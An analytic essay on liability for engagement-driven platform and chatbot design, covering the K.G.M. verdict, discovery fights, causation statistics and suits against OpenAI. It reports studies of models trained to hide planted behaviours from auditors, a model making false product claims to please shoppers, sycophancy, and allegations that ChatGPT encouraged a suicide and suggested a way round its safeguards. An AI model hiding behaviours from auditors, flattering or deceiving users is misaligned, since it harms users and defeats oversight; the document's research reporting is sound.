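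Other researchers plant a behaviour and see whether auditors can find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or deferring to users, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right 35.5 per cent of the time, which counted as success.

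The best tools were programs that generated many varied prompts. Prompts that had the model continue plain text outside the chat format raised success to 58 per cent, and prompts that had it write the user's next message raised success to 53.2 per cent. Marks and colleagues had used both techniques in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools, and one that tried to steer models towards honesty cut success to 22.3 per cent.

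These results weaken the case for demanding a model's parameters, at least with current tools. But outsiders are still at a disadvantage, because a consumer app doesn't let them remove the chat format or write the model's side of the conversation. A court could order the company to allow both without making it hand over the model. The experiment also measured success at finding behaviours, not explaining them, so an investigator who correctly reports that a chatbot flatters people still has to find out why. Most of the behaviours have nothing to do with reward. Sheshadri and colleagues planted them with example conversations and invented documents, and the models trained on conversations were harder to audit.

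### Obtaining the records

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other. Stanford Law School says of the 2026 verdicts against Meta that discovery "is where the cases were won". Plaintiffs in the social media litigation have obtained internal surveys, experiments, presentations and staff messages. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design* reports one internal finding that an Instagram feature had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months of 2023. The institute's *Measuring Risk 2* (2026) describes similar records on how Snap and YouTube weighed safety against engagement and growth.

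Some internal records concern the objective itself rather than a particular feature. In a discussion quoted in the school districts' brief, a senior data scientist at Meta with a doctorate in neuroscience worried that "driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive". A jury would probably find this expert's worry persuasive, even though it is not a measurement.

The parties fought over how far back the search for documents should go. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Platform Design* (2025), a working draft meant to help lawyers in future cases, reports that Meta offered documents from 2015 onwards, and from 2008 for some features. The court instead set the start date at 2006 for Facebook's News Feed, 2009 for algorithmic recommendations, endless scroll and the "like" button, and 2012 for most other matters. For TikTok, the court chose January 2016, about a year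 before launch, because the plaintiffs argued that the company had built the app from parts of earlier products. Early records may show why a company chose an objective and what else it considered.

Companies raised several objections:

- Section 230 and the First Amendment, they argued, protected algorithmic recommendations even from discovery.
- Source code is a trade secret. In a separate privacy case, TikTok offered only a restricted inspection in Los Angeles after a judge had ordered it to produce its code, according to the plaintiffs.
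- The search would be too burdensome. Snap said that one search might crash the system holding its documents, and the court told it to produce sworn confirmation from the supplier.
- Lawyers had directed the work. In a discrimination case against the software company Workday, the court let it withhold audits of its own product on this ground.

Courts usually handle trade secrets with a protective order, which limits who can see the material. In a case about Google's location tracking, the judge let the plaintiffs show highly confidential documents to a computer scientist over Google's objection. To protect models, Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could work in a secure room at the company, or develop their tests on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. The second arrangement would suit a retraining test, since the expert could specify every run without holding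 the parameters.

Privilege is a more serious obstacle, because a company could route its most sensitive tests through its lawyers, though this doesn't always work. *Judge Blocks Meta’s Bid to Hide Key Documents*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Beasley Allen, recounts how a judge in Washington, D.C., refused to let Meta take back documents it had already handed over.

Records can also be deleted during a lawsuit. In *Griffith v. TikTok*, a case about people who did not use the app, TikTok kept deleting their data after 14 days. The court refused to punish TikTok because it found no sign that the deleted data differed in any important way from a sample the company had produced. A claimant cannot count on a sample to replace a deleted reward model, so an early demand to preserve specific checkpoints and weights is more useful than a broad one made later.

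### Will companies stop looking?

Plaintiffs have used Meta's own research against it. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* warns companies' lawyers that every internal debate about engagement features is now potential evidence. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes a concern that firms, including AI developers that now examine how their models behave, will respond by cutting back on sensitive studies.

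The concern that liability deters companies from studying harm is reasonable, but bad publicity would give them reason to avoid such research even if nobody could sue. Meta halted Project Mercury around 2020, before the current wave of lawsuits. In the school districts' brief, an employee worries that if the results were bad and leaked, the company would look like tobacco firms that had hidden their research. More recently, Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, told a Tennessee jury that the company had restricted a large study of young users' harmful experiences (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*). Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that newly released documents show Meta rebuffing staff who wanted to study teenagers' health.

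The legal test also affects the incentive. In a negligence case, a company that never studied a danger can say it did not know, though the claimant can reply that a careful company would have found out. California's risk-benefit test puts the burden of proof on the maker, so there a lack of research hurts the company. The worry is therefore strongest for negligence claims, which is what the jury decided in *K.G.M.*

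Companies are unlikely to stop A/B testing, because they need it to run the business, but they can easily stop asking teenagers how they feel. If they stop asking, claimants will have fewer frank reports to read to a jury and will depend more on experts who can find signs of harm in logs the company kept for another purpose.

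## How courts connect design to one person's injury

Company records can show that a design changed what users saw or how long they stayed, but a claimant must also prove that the design injured a particular person. A Los Angeles jury considered that question in early 2026 in *K.G.M.* The plaintiff's lawyers call it the first US social media addiction case to reach a jury (Social Media Victims Law Center, *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict*, 2026).

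K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, testified that she had been hooked on the apps since childhood and blamed them for making her mental health problems worse. TikTok and Snap, also defendants, settled before the trial for undisclosed sums, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026). The remaining defendants were Meta, for Instagram, and Google, for YouTube.

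Judge Carolyn Kuhl had rejected the product claims, leaving only negligence and negligent failure to warn, so the jury could not find that either platform was a defective product.

According to PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, K.G.M.'s lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* adds that they also blamed recommendation systems that kept choosing material to hold her attention. The complaint about recommendation systems comes close to blaming a training objective, and Judge Kuhl treated it differently from the others.

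### The evidence before trial

Kuhl first had to decide which experts the jury could hear. In California, the judge checks whether an expert's opinion has enough scientific support, and the jury decides whether it is right. In September 2025 she admitted 10 of the 11 experts the companies had challenged, as Clough (2025) reported in *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm*. Their testimony had to concern the design of the platforms, not the posts.

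Dr Bagot gave an opinion on general causation. She concluded that certain features of YouTube could cause the kinds of mental harm K.G.M. alleged, and her report discussed how autoplay makes a platform addictive. She also wrote that Snapchat features such as infinite scroll and rewards for frequent use were designed to maximise adolescents' engagement. In her account, the harm comes from features whose purpose is engagement.

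Much of the evidence on specific causation described in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) came from K.G.M. herself. She testified that Instagram's infinite scroll had harmed her, that YouTube's autoplay had contributed to her addiction, and that TikTok's endless scrolling had interfered with her sleep. In the order, dated 5 November 2025, Kuhl refused to end the case before trial. Her brief reasoning about Snap, then still a defendant, was that K.G.M. had used Snapchat and an expert had said its features could cause such harms, so a jury could conclude that they had caused hers.

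That is a short step from general to specific causation. It is enough at this stage because the judge asks only whether there is a factual dispute for a jury, but it would not satisfy an epidemiologist, since K.G.M. might have become depressed for another reason. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, pointed out that K.G.M. had mental health problems before she joined TikTok. Kuhl answered that the jury should decide whether TikTok had contributed to those problems or increased them.

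The failure-to-warn claim requires a different comparison, between a family that received a warning and one that did not. K.G.M.'s mother testified that she learned of the dangers from a *60 Minutes* programme long after her daughter had started using the apps. She said that if she had known earlier, she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone". People are often wrong about what they would have done, but a jury can judge her testimony more easily than it can imagine a differently designed Instagram.

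### Why there was no separate ruling on recommendations

Meta had asked for separate rulings on 20 injuries, features and warnings. In one request, it argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred any claim about recommended content. Google asked for a similar ruling on YouTube's "curated" feeds.

Kuhl declined on procedural grounds. Under California law, a judge can make such a ruling before trial only if it disposes of a whole cause of action, a defence, a claim for damages or an issue of duty. K.G.M. had one negligence claim against each company, not a separate claim for each feature. Her refusal therefore doesn't mean she thought a company could be liable for its recommendations. In July 2024 Kuhl had already ruled that Section 230 barred liability based on some types of features.

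Meta also objected that infinite scroll had only led K.G.M. to more posts. Kuhl replied that a feature can cause harm even if it works by keeping someone looking at harmful material. A claimant could make the same argument about an engagement objective, which also keeps people looking, but that argument was not before the jury.

### What the jury was and was not asked

*Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) reports that Kuhl told the jurors they could hold a company liable only for harm from a feature or activity that was part of its platform's design or operation. They could not hold it liable for allowing other people's content on the platform or for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M.

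The Los Angeles Superior Court's filed *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) begins with the question "Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?" The second question is whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M., and the other five concern warnings. None of the seven mentions infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations or any objective. The jurors received the same opening questions about YouTube.

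The jury was therefore not asked about the recommendation objective. It also wasn't asked about infinite scroll or autoplay by name, though those were among the features at issue and the instructions let jurors blame them. A "yes" does not show which features they blamed. Calvert writes that the jury found that third-party content was not what harmed K.G.M. That follows from the instructions if the jurors obeyed them, but the form has no question about it.

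Separating infinite scroll from the ranking is harder than the instruction makes it sound, because each makes the other more effective. Suppose a teenager would spend the following time on an app each night:

| | Posts in date order | Posts ranked for engagement |
|---|---|---|
| The feed stops after each page | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| The feed never stops | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |

Removing either infinite scroll or the engagement ranking from the real product, in the bottom right corner, saves 1.5 hours, although the two together add only two hours. Infinite scroll therefore adds 1.5 hours if the jurors leave the ranking in place, but only half an hour if they imagine the feed without it. The first comparison fits California law better, since a company cannot escape liability by pointing to another contributing cause. A jury could therefore properly find that infinite scroll was a substantial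 factor without deciding anything about the objective, even if the objective did as much harm.

On 25 March 2026 the jury answered "yes" to every question on negligence and warnings. Each vote was ten to two in K.G.M.'s favour, Good Morning America reported. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to Google. Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that the jury then added punitive damages of $2.1 million for Meta and $900,000 for Google. These match the 70 to 30 split and bring the total to $6 million.

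### The June ruling and the appeal

Meta and Google asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and she refused on 9 June. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she noted she had repeatedly instructed the jury not to consider content. She also found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. regardless of what K.G.M. viewed.

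Kuhl's finding about YouTube comes closest to addressing a training objective. She saw substantial evidence that its features "would maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. She was describing what the features did, and asking only whether a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict on the evidence. She did not rule that maximising engagement is itself a fault, or that a company is negligent whenever it ranks videos by predicted watch-time.

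Meta filed a notice of appeal in early July. Google said it would appeal too, and KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) soon reported that both companies were appealing. A notice only starts the process, and the companies make their arguments in later filings. Calvert expects a central issue to be whether Kuhl should have dismissed the case under Section 230 before it reached a jury. If the appeals court decides the case on that ground, it may say little about causation.

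### The second trial that ended without a verdict

*K.G.M.* was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. R.K.C., a Florida boy, was to be the next plaintiff. He reached confidential settlements with Google, TikTok and Snap, according to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy not destiny*. In July 2026, days before jury selection, he dropped his remaining claims against Meta without payment. Meta said discovery had shown how little he used its product on average, as reported in Daily Journal's *Florida minor drops Meta claims days before bellwether trial* (2026). Low use weakens the argument for specific causation even if experts agree that heavy use is dangerous.

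In August Kuhl denied Meta's motion for judgment on negligence claims about its design features. MLex's *Meta denied judgment against claims in California social media addiction case* (2026) reports that she said expert evidence tended to show that Meta's platforms could cause, and did cause, the alleged harms. She added that a jury could attribute the harm to Meta's design rather than to a third party.

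Jury selection in the second trial began on 28 October. K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, was suing Meta and Snap, and S.J., a 16-year-old girl, was suing Snap (*Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap*, 2026). They complained of endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, among other features (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*). Meta settled with K.D.B. on 30 October, and Snap settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November, two days before opening statements (Kitson, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, 2026). The second trial therefore produced no finding on causation, and the settlements do not supply one, because a company may pay to avoid a trial it expects to win.

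### From a raised risk to one person's illness

Expert evidence on general causation usually comes from comparisons between groups. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 teenagers who do not use an app become depressed, and that 140 of every 1,000 otherwise similar users do. The relative risk, RR, is 140/100, or 1.4. Of the 140 depressed users, 100 would have become depressed anyway and 40 would not. The app therefore accounts for 40/140 of the cases, or 29 per cent. In general,

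share of users' cases due to the app = (RR − 1) / RR

| Relative risk | Cases per 1,000 users | Cases beyond the expected 100 | Share due to the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| 1.4 | 140 | 40 | 29% |
| 2.0 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 250 | 150 | 60% |

If a court knows nothing about a depressed user except that she used the app, this share is also the probability that the app caused her depression. A claimant must show that causation is more likely than not, so the share must exceed 50 per cent, which requires a relative risk above 2.

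Some courts have adopted this threshold. When *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about a drug for morning sickness, returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. The Texas Supreme Court took a similar view of the same drug in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997). The threshold is appealing because it connects the statistics directly to the burden of proof and gives judges a consistent way to reject weak claims. In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), however, the New Jersey Supreme Court treated a relative risk of 2 as one piece of evidence among others. A claimant in New Jersey with a lower relative risk might still succeed if doctors could rule out other causes.

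New Jersey's approach is better suited to mental health, because an average can be badly wrong about an individual. Meta often pointed to K.G.M.'s turbulent home life. Suppose that such a home triples the risk of depression, from 100 to 300 in 1,000, and consider three ways the app might affect children who live in one:

| Effect of the app on children in troubled homes | Cases per 1,000 users | Share due to the app |
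|---|---|---|
| It adds 40 cases, as it does among other children | 340 | 12% |
| It multiplies the risk by 1.4, as it does among other children | 420 | 29% |
| It affects these children much more strongly | 650 | 54% |

The troubled home could therefore help either side. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board, which Calvert quotes, cited K.G.M.'s early exposure to domestic abuse as a reason to doubt that the apps caused her illness. The board noted that such exposure can make people more vulnerable to mental illness. If it also makes people more vulnerable to the apps, her case is stronger. A court could learn which row of the table applies only from a study of children in such homes.

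The formula also counts only extra cases. If an app brings on depression at 15 that would otherwise have begun at 18, a study that counts cases at age 20 will find a relative risk of 1, although each of these people lost three years of health because of the app. The formula also assumes that the study measured an effect of the app. If depressed teenagers use the app more, the relative risk could be 2.5 even if the app harms nobody.

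A claimant who blames an app's objective faces a further problem, because the relevant comparison is with the same app under a different objective. Suppose that 250 of every 1,000 users become depressed, that 200 would do so under a safer objective, and that 100 would do so without the app. The app accounts for 150 of the 250 cases, or 60 per cent, but the choice of objective accounts for only 50, or 20 per cent. An expert could therefore prove that the app more than doubled the risk without proving that its objective probably caused the claimant's illness.

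### What "substantial factor" changes

The second question on the *K.G.M.* verdict form used California's "substantial factor" test. This test relaxes what a claimant has to prove, but the jurors still had to find it more likely than not that Meta's negligence had contributed to K.G.M.'s harm.

This matters most when an injury comes in degrees. Suppose an app makes every depressed user somewhat more depressed but causes depression in only a few healthy people. The relative risk of a diagnosis might be 1.4, which is below the doubling threshold, yet the app has contributed to the suffering of every depressed user. Kuhl's answer to ByteDance, that TikTok might have increased harms K.G.M. already had, allows for this kind of injury.

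The test helps much less with an outcome that either happens or does not, such as a death. Courts must then return to the "but for" question, and the 29 per cent figure is still a problem for the claimant. Asbestos cases are a partial exception. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the state's Supreme Court let claimants succeed by proving that a company's asbestos had contributed substantially to their risk of cancer, since nobody could tell which fibres had started the tumour. A lawyer could compare those fibres to the thousands of recommendations a teenager receives, but medical science had already established that asbestos causes cancer, and the evidence on ranking objectives is much weaker.

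R Street Institute, which favours limited government, argues that causation should be "a major limit" on design claims because mental health injuries rarely have one source. It would require a claimant to identify a particular design decision, show that the danger was foreseeable, say what a careful company would have done about it, and link that failure to the injury. These requirements are sensible. When jurors answer a general question about "design or operation", it is impossible to tell whether they agreed on any of the four. But in California, a claim can succeed even if the injury had several causes, as long as the company's carelessness was a real one.

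### How the Raines plead their case against OpenAI

Chatbot conversations leave a written record, so a court can read the product's messages to the injured person in the days before the injury. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who killed himself that April. They rely heavily on his ChatGPT logs. By their count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

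The Raines plead design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users psychologically dependent. The features they blame include a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and heightened sycophancy that affirmed whatever Adam felt. They treat engagement mainly as the motive for these choices and sycophancy as one defect among several, and they do not single out a reward signal. They asked the court to order mostly safeguards, such as age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, all of which OpenAI could add without changing the training objective.

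In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint and came somewhat closer to challenging the training objective. They alleged that OpenAI had twice weakened its written rules on suicide before Adam's death, so that ChatGPT would continue conversations it had previously been meant to refuse. Written rules can guide the people and programs that score a model's replies during training, but the Raines would need OpenAI's training records to prove that these rules did.

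Stephanie Gray filed *Gray v. OpenAI* in January 2026, after the suicide of her 40-year-old son, Austin Gordon. She also blames GPT-4o, alleging that its design encouraged an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. Because Gordon was an adult, age checks and parental controls could not have protected him. Her case therefore depends more on how the model itself behaved towards a distressed adult, and so on how OpenAI trained it.

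### OpenAI's answer on causation and misuse

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also blamed misuse. Its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from bypassing its safeguards or using it for self-harm.

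Adam's history does not by itself defeat the claim, for the reason Kuhl gave ByteDance. But the jury would have to decide whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had responded differently, and his history makes that harder. The messages urging him to seek help are better evidence for OpenAI because they show that the model did not simply agree with him throughout, although a jury could conclude that it detected the danger and continued anyway.

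Misuse looks like a weaker defence. In California, a company that relies on it must show that the misuse was too extraordinary to be reasonably foreseeable. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate came out after Adam's death, but it is hard to call conversations that common extraordinary. R Street Institute argues that courts should consider whether a user repeatedly and deliberately defeated meaningful safeguards. That seems fair in general, but the Raines allege that ChatGPT itself suggested a way round them.

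Suicide adds a legal difficulty that K.G.M. did not face. Courts have traditionally treated it as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court allowed an exception where a defendant's negligence caused an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. The California Supreme Court held in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) that pastors had no legal duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had counselled. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to the pastors, but the Raines could reply that they accuse it of encouraging Adam's suicide, not merely of failing to prevent it.

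Even a jury that accepted this reply would not have found the training objective at fault. In the earlier invented example, training raised a model's rate of endorsing a false claim from 30 to 76 per cent. The relative risk is 76/30, or about 2.5, so the reward for agreement probably caused any given endorsement, with a probability of about 61 per cent. Suppose an expert is also 70 per cent sure that a harmful endorsement changed what the user did. If the two judgments are independent, the probability that the reward caused the harm is 0.61 × 0.70, or about 43 per cent, which is less likely than not even though each step is more likely than not. A claimant who names the chatbot's behaviour as the defect needs to prove only that the endorsement changed what the user did, which is a strong reason to plead the case that way.

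California courts did not have to examine any of these links to coordinate the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431). Coordination lets one judge manage discovery and pretrial rulings. The February 2026 coordination order did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or had injured anyone.

### Trials of chatbots on people

Two sets of randomised trials bear on general causation in these suits. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, including when users described deception or illegal acts. It then reported three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives.

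In the 2025 preprint, participants who had one live conversation with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to a less sycophantic version, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, disliked extra flattery in decisions about money and policy. People may welcome flattery more when the subject is their own conduct.

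These experiments are good evidence that sycophantic replies can change someone's judgement, because the researchers randomly assigned who received them. That is part of what a claimant in a chatbot case must prove. But the researchers measured intentions straight after a conversation about an ordinary quarrel, and a lower willingness to apologise is very different from a psychiatric injury. They also compared kinds of reply rather than training objectives.

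Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT in one of nine ways for four weeks. Depending on the group, the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and participants talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it.

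The versions people were assigned had small, mixed effects. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but less so among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Most strikingly, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, whichever version they had.

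Randomisation does not support that last result, which a claimant would want to quote, because participants chose how long to chat. Loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. OpenAI could not fairly cite the trial as proof of safety either, because it had no group without a chatbot and the average participant used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day. The researchers also did not vary how sycophantic the model was, so their results cannot show how a different reward for user approval would have affected anyone's loneliness.

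## Whether a safer objective was available

A claimant who blames a training objective usually has to name the one the company should have used and show that it would have reduced the harm while keeping the product useful. Many states require proof of such an alternative, and California courts still consider it when weighing a product's risks against its benefits.

The claimant also has to say where in the company the change belongs. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, reported on a workshop with participants from seven large platforms. They pointed out that "the platform maximises engagement" can mean four different things:

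| Level | What the company tries to raise |
|---|---|
| Company goals | Overall figures such as daily users or revenue |
| Team goals over 6 to 12 months | The difference between ordinary users and a holdout group |
| Launch decisions | Results of a test lasting a week or two |
| Ranking formula | Predicted clicks, comments and so on for each post |

The fault may lie in the rule a company uses to decide which changes to launch, even when the formula is easy to fix. YouTube once lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-like videos. Three weeks later people were watching 0.5 per cent less, but by three months they were watching more than a holdout group. A company that judged the change on two weeks of watch time would have rejected it.

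Facebook ran roughly the reverse experiment, giving a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, these users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Both companies' results help a claimant answer the objection that a better feed costs too much, but they concern low-quality content, and neither company measured injuries.

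### Other signals for a feed

Most proposals for a safer feed keep the engagement predictions and add terms to the formula:

score = engagement + *a* × survey + *b* × quality + *c* × bridging

When *a*, *b* and *c* are zero, this is ordinary engagement ranking. In the two-post example, "worth my time" was a survey term with a weight of 2.

A platform obtains a survey term by asking a small random sample of users about particular posts and training a model to predict everyone else's answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already did this. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. So a version of the extra weight in the two-post example existed years before the current trials. The predictions are rough, though. One platform reported a typical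 correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 1 would be perfect.

A post has the same quality score for every viewer. The score may come from paid raters or from a classifier that detects clickbait, spam or insults.

Bridging rewards posts that people from opposed groups both approve of. A simple version scores each post by the lower of two approval rates, as in this invented example:

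| | Group 1 approves | Group 2 approves | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post C | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Post D | 45% | 40% | 42.5% | 40% |

Bridging, which favors items approved by people who usually disagree, can put a different item first than ranking by average approval does. Twitter used a version of bridging to choose which user-written corrections to display under misleading posts, and its researchers found that readers rated the chosen corrections as more helpful. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality.

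The evidence from whole feeds is thinner. One arm of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge replaced political and social posts with posts a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable. On its own, it had no significant effect on polarisation, and people spent less time on X. Stray and colleagues found that the arm rewarding constructive posts and penalising insults did reduce polarisation, without significantly worsening people's reported experience. That objective is probably the best-tested alternative for a feed, but nobody in *K.G.M.* was suing over polarisation. A diet video that Republicans and Democrats both enjoy would score well on bridging and could still hurt a teenager with an eating disorder.

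Engineers can optimise for long-term retention without adding a term to the objective, by choosing the weights that keep the most people coming back after several months. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, and retention later rose. Watch time, which claimants now attack, was once an improvement. Retention is similarly weak as an answer to an addiction claim, because a person who cannot stop using an app also comes back every day.

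For most injury claims, a narrower change is more promising. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on YouTube that aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5 per cent of users most exposed to it, rather than by the average user. One platform at the workshop had found that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that raising general wellbeing was very hard.

### Other rewards for a chatbot

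An obvious remedy for the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues described is to subtract a penalty from the score of replies that agree with the user. In the earlier example, a reward advantage of 0.5 raised a model's rate of endorsing a false claim from 30 to 76 per cent, with beta at 0.25. The table shows the same example with a penalty for agreeing. Its last column assumes that the model initially agrees with correct users 90 per cent of the time and that the penalty applies equally to true and false claims.

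| Penalty for agreeing | Model agrees when the user is wrong | Model agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 55% |

The largest penalty nearly eliminates endorsements of false claims, but the model then fails to agree with 45 per cent of the people who are right. A useful penalty must therefore apply only when the model agrees with a false claim, so training must include a way to check the facts.

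Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, combined such terms by splitting the reward into five parts: resisting pressure, using the evidence provided, staying consistent, avoiding agreement for its own sake and being factually correct. Sycophancy fell on all their measures in five models. It also fell by up to 17 percentage points on a test in which the user hints at an answer, although the training had included no pressure of that kind. This is good evidence that a different reward can reduce sycophancy generally. But a reward for factual correctness needs answers that can be checked, such as a sum or a date, and the question of whether someone should cut off their mother has no such answer.

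A company could also keep the same training method and change who rates the replies. Under the earlier formula, endorsement of the false claim would fall from 76 per cent to 8 per cent if trained experts chose the agreeing reply 40 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for users. Experts cost more than a thumbs-up button and see far fewer conversations. They may also misjudge what a particular user needs.

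Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, changed when the rating happens. In their main test, a chatbot advised simulated shoppers on three products. It could see all the products' features, while the shopper could not. The researchers scored the outcome as follows:

- 0 if the shopper bought nothing;
- minus 1 if the product lacked the feature the shopper needed;
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so that paying $500 when $400 would have done scored 0.8.

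When shoppers rated the advice right after the conversation, training made them steadily more satisfied while their outcomes got worse, and the average outcome ended below zero. One model falsely told a shopper who wanted an 8K television that two of the products were 8K. In the other version, shoppers learned what they had bought before rating the advice. Satisfaction and outcomes then improved together, and the model said that none of the televisions was 8K. Exaggeration no longer raised ratings, because the simulated outcome depended on the real product, not on the chatbot's claims.

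Liang and colleagues found the same improvement in a study with human participants. Their paper came out in January 2025, three months before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so a claimant could argue that the idea was available in time. OpenAI could reply that the models were small, that another language model supplied the training ratings, and that the consequences of a purchase are much easier to simulate than those of six months of emotional support.

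### Newer commercial models

OpenAI changed its reward after the GPT-4o episode. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, 64 per cent lower than the latest GPT-4o's 0.145. The version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early tests on real users, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones.

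Those are large reductions, and the main model also made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o. But the comparison isn't a retraining test, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. A model trained to lower a sycophancy score should also do well on that score, so a test with an independent grader would be more convincing. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so a claimant harmed in April would still have to prove that OpenAI could have made these reductions in time.

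Anthropic also reports falling sycophancy, with some loss of charm. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over the previous Sonnet, but says "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, are slightly more common. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model from September, describes about 4,100 sessions in which other Claude models probed the model and another Claude model judged the results. The model was less sycophantic than its predecessors. It was also less warm, less fun and more of a wet blanket than Mythos 5, though the judge often rated it better on measures such as whether it was good for the user.

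Less flattery may not have caused the colder tone, since these models also differ in many other ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than the models before it, yet was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgemental caveats. That result concerns harmful requests, not flattery, but it makes it harder for a company to argue that safer models are colder in general. The company would need to show that the particular alternative the claimant proposes would have made its model colder.

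### What the old objective has in its favour

Engagement partly reflects real value to users. Twitter kept one group on a chronological feed from 2016, and by 2022 they were seeing about 38 per cent fewer posts a day than other users. Impulse presumably explains part of that gap, but people also return to a feed because it shows them things they like. Facebook's own staff criticised its "meaningful social interactions" ranking for spreading anger, but in a 2018 test it raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group.

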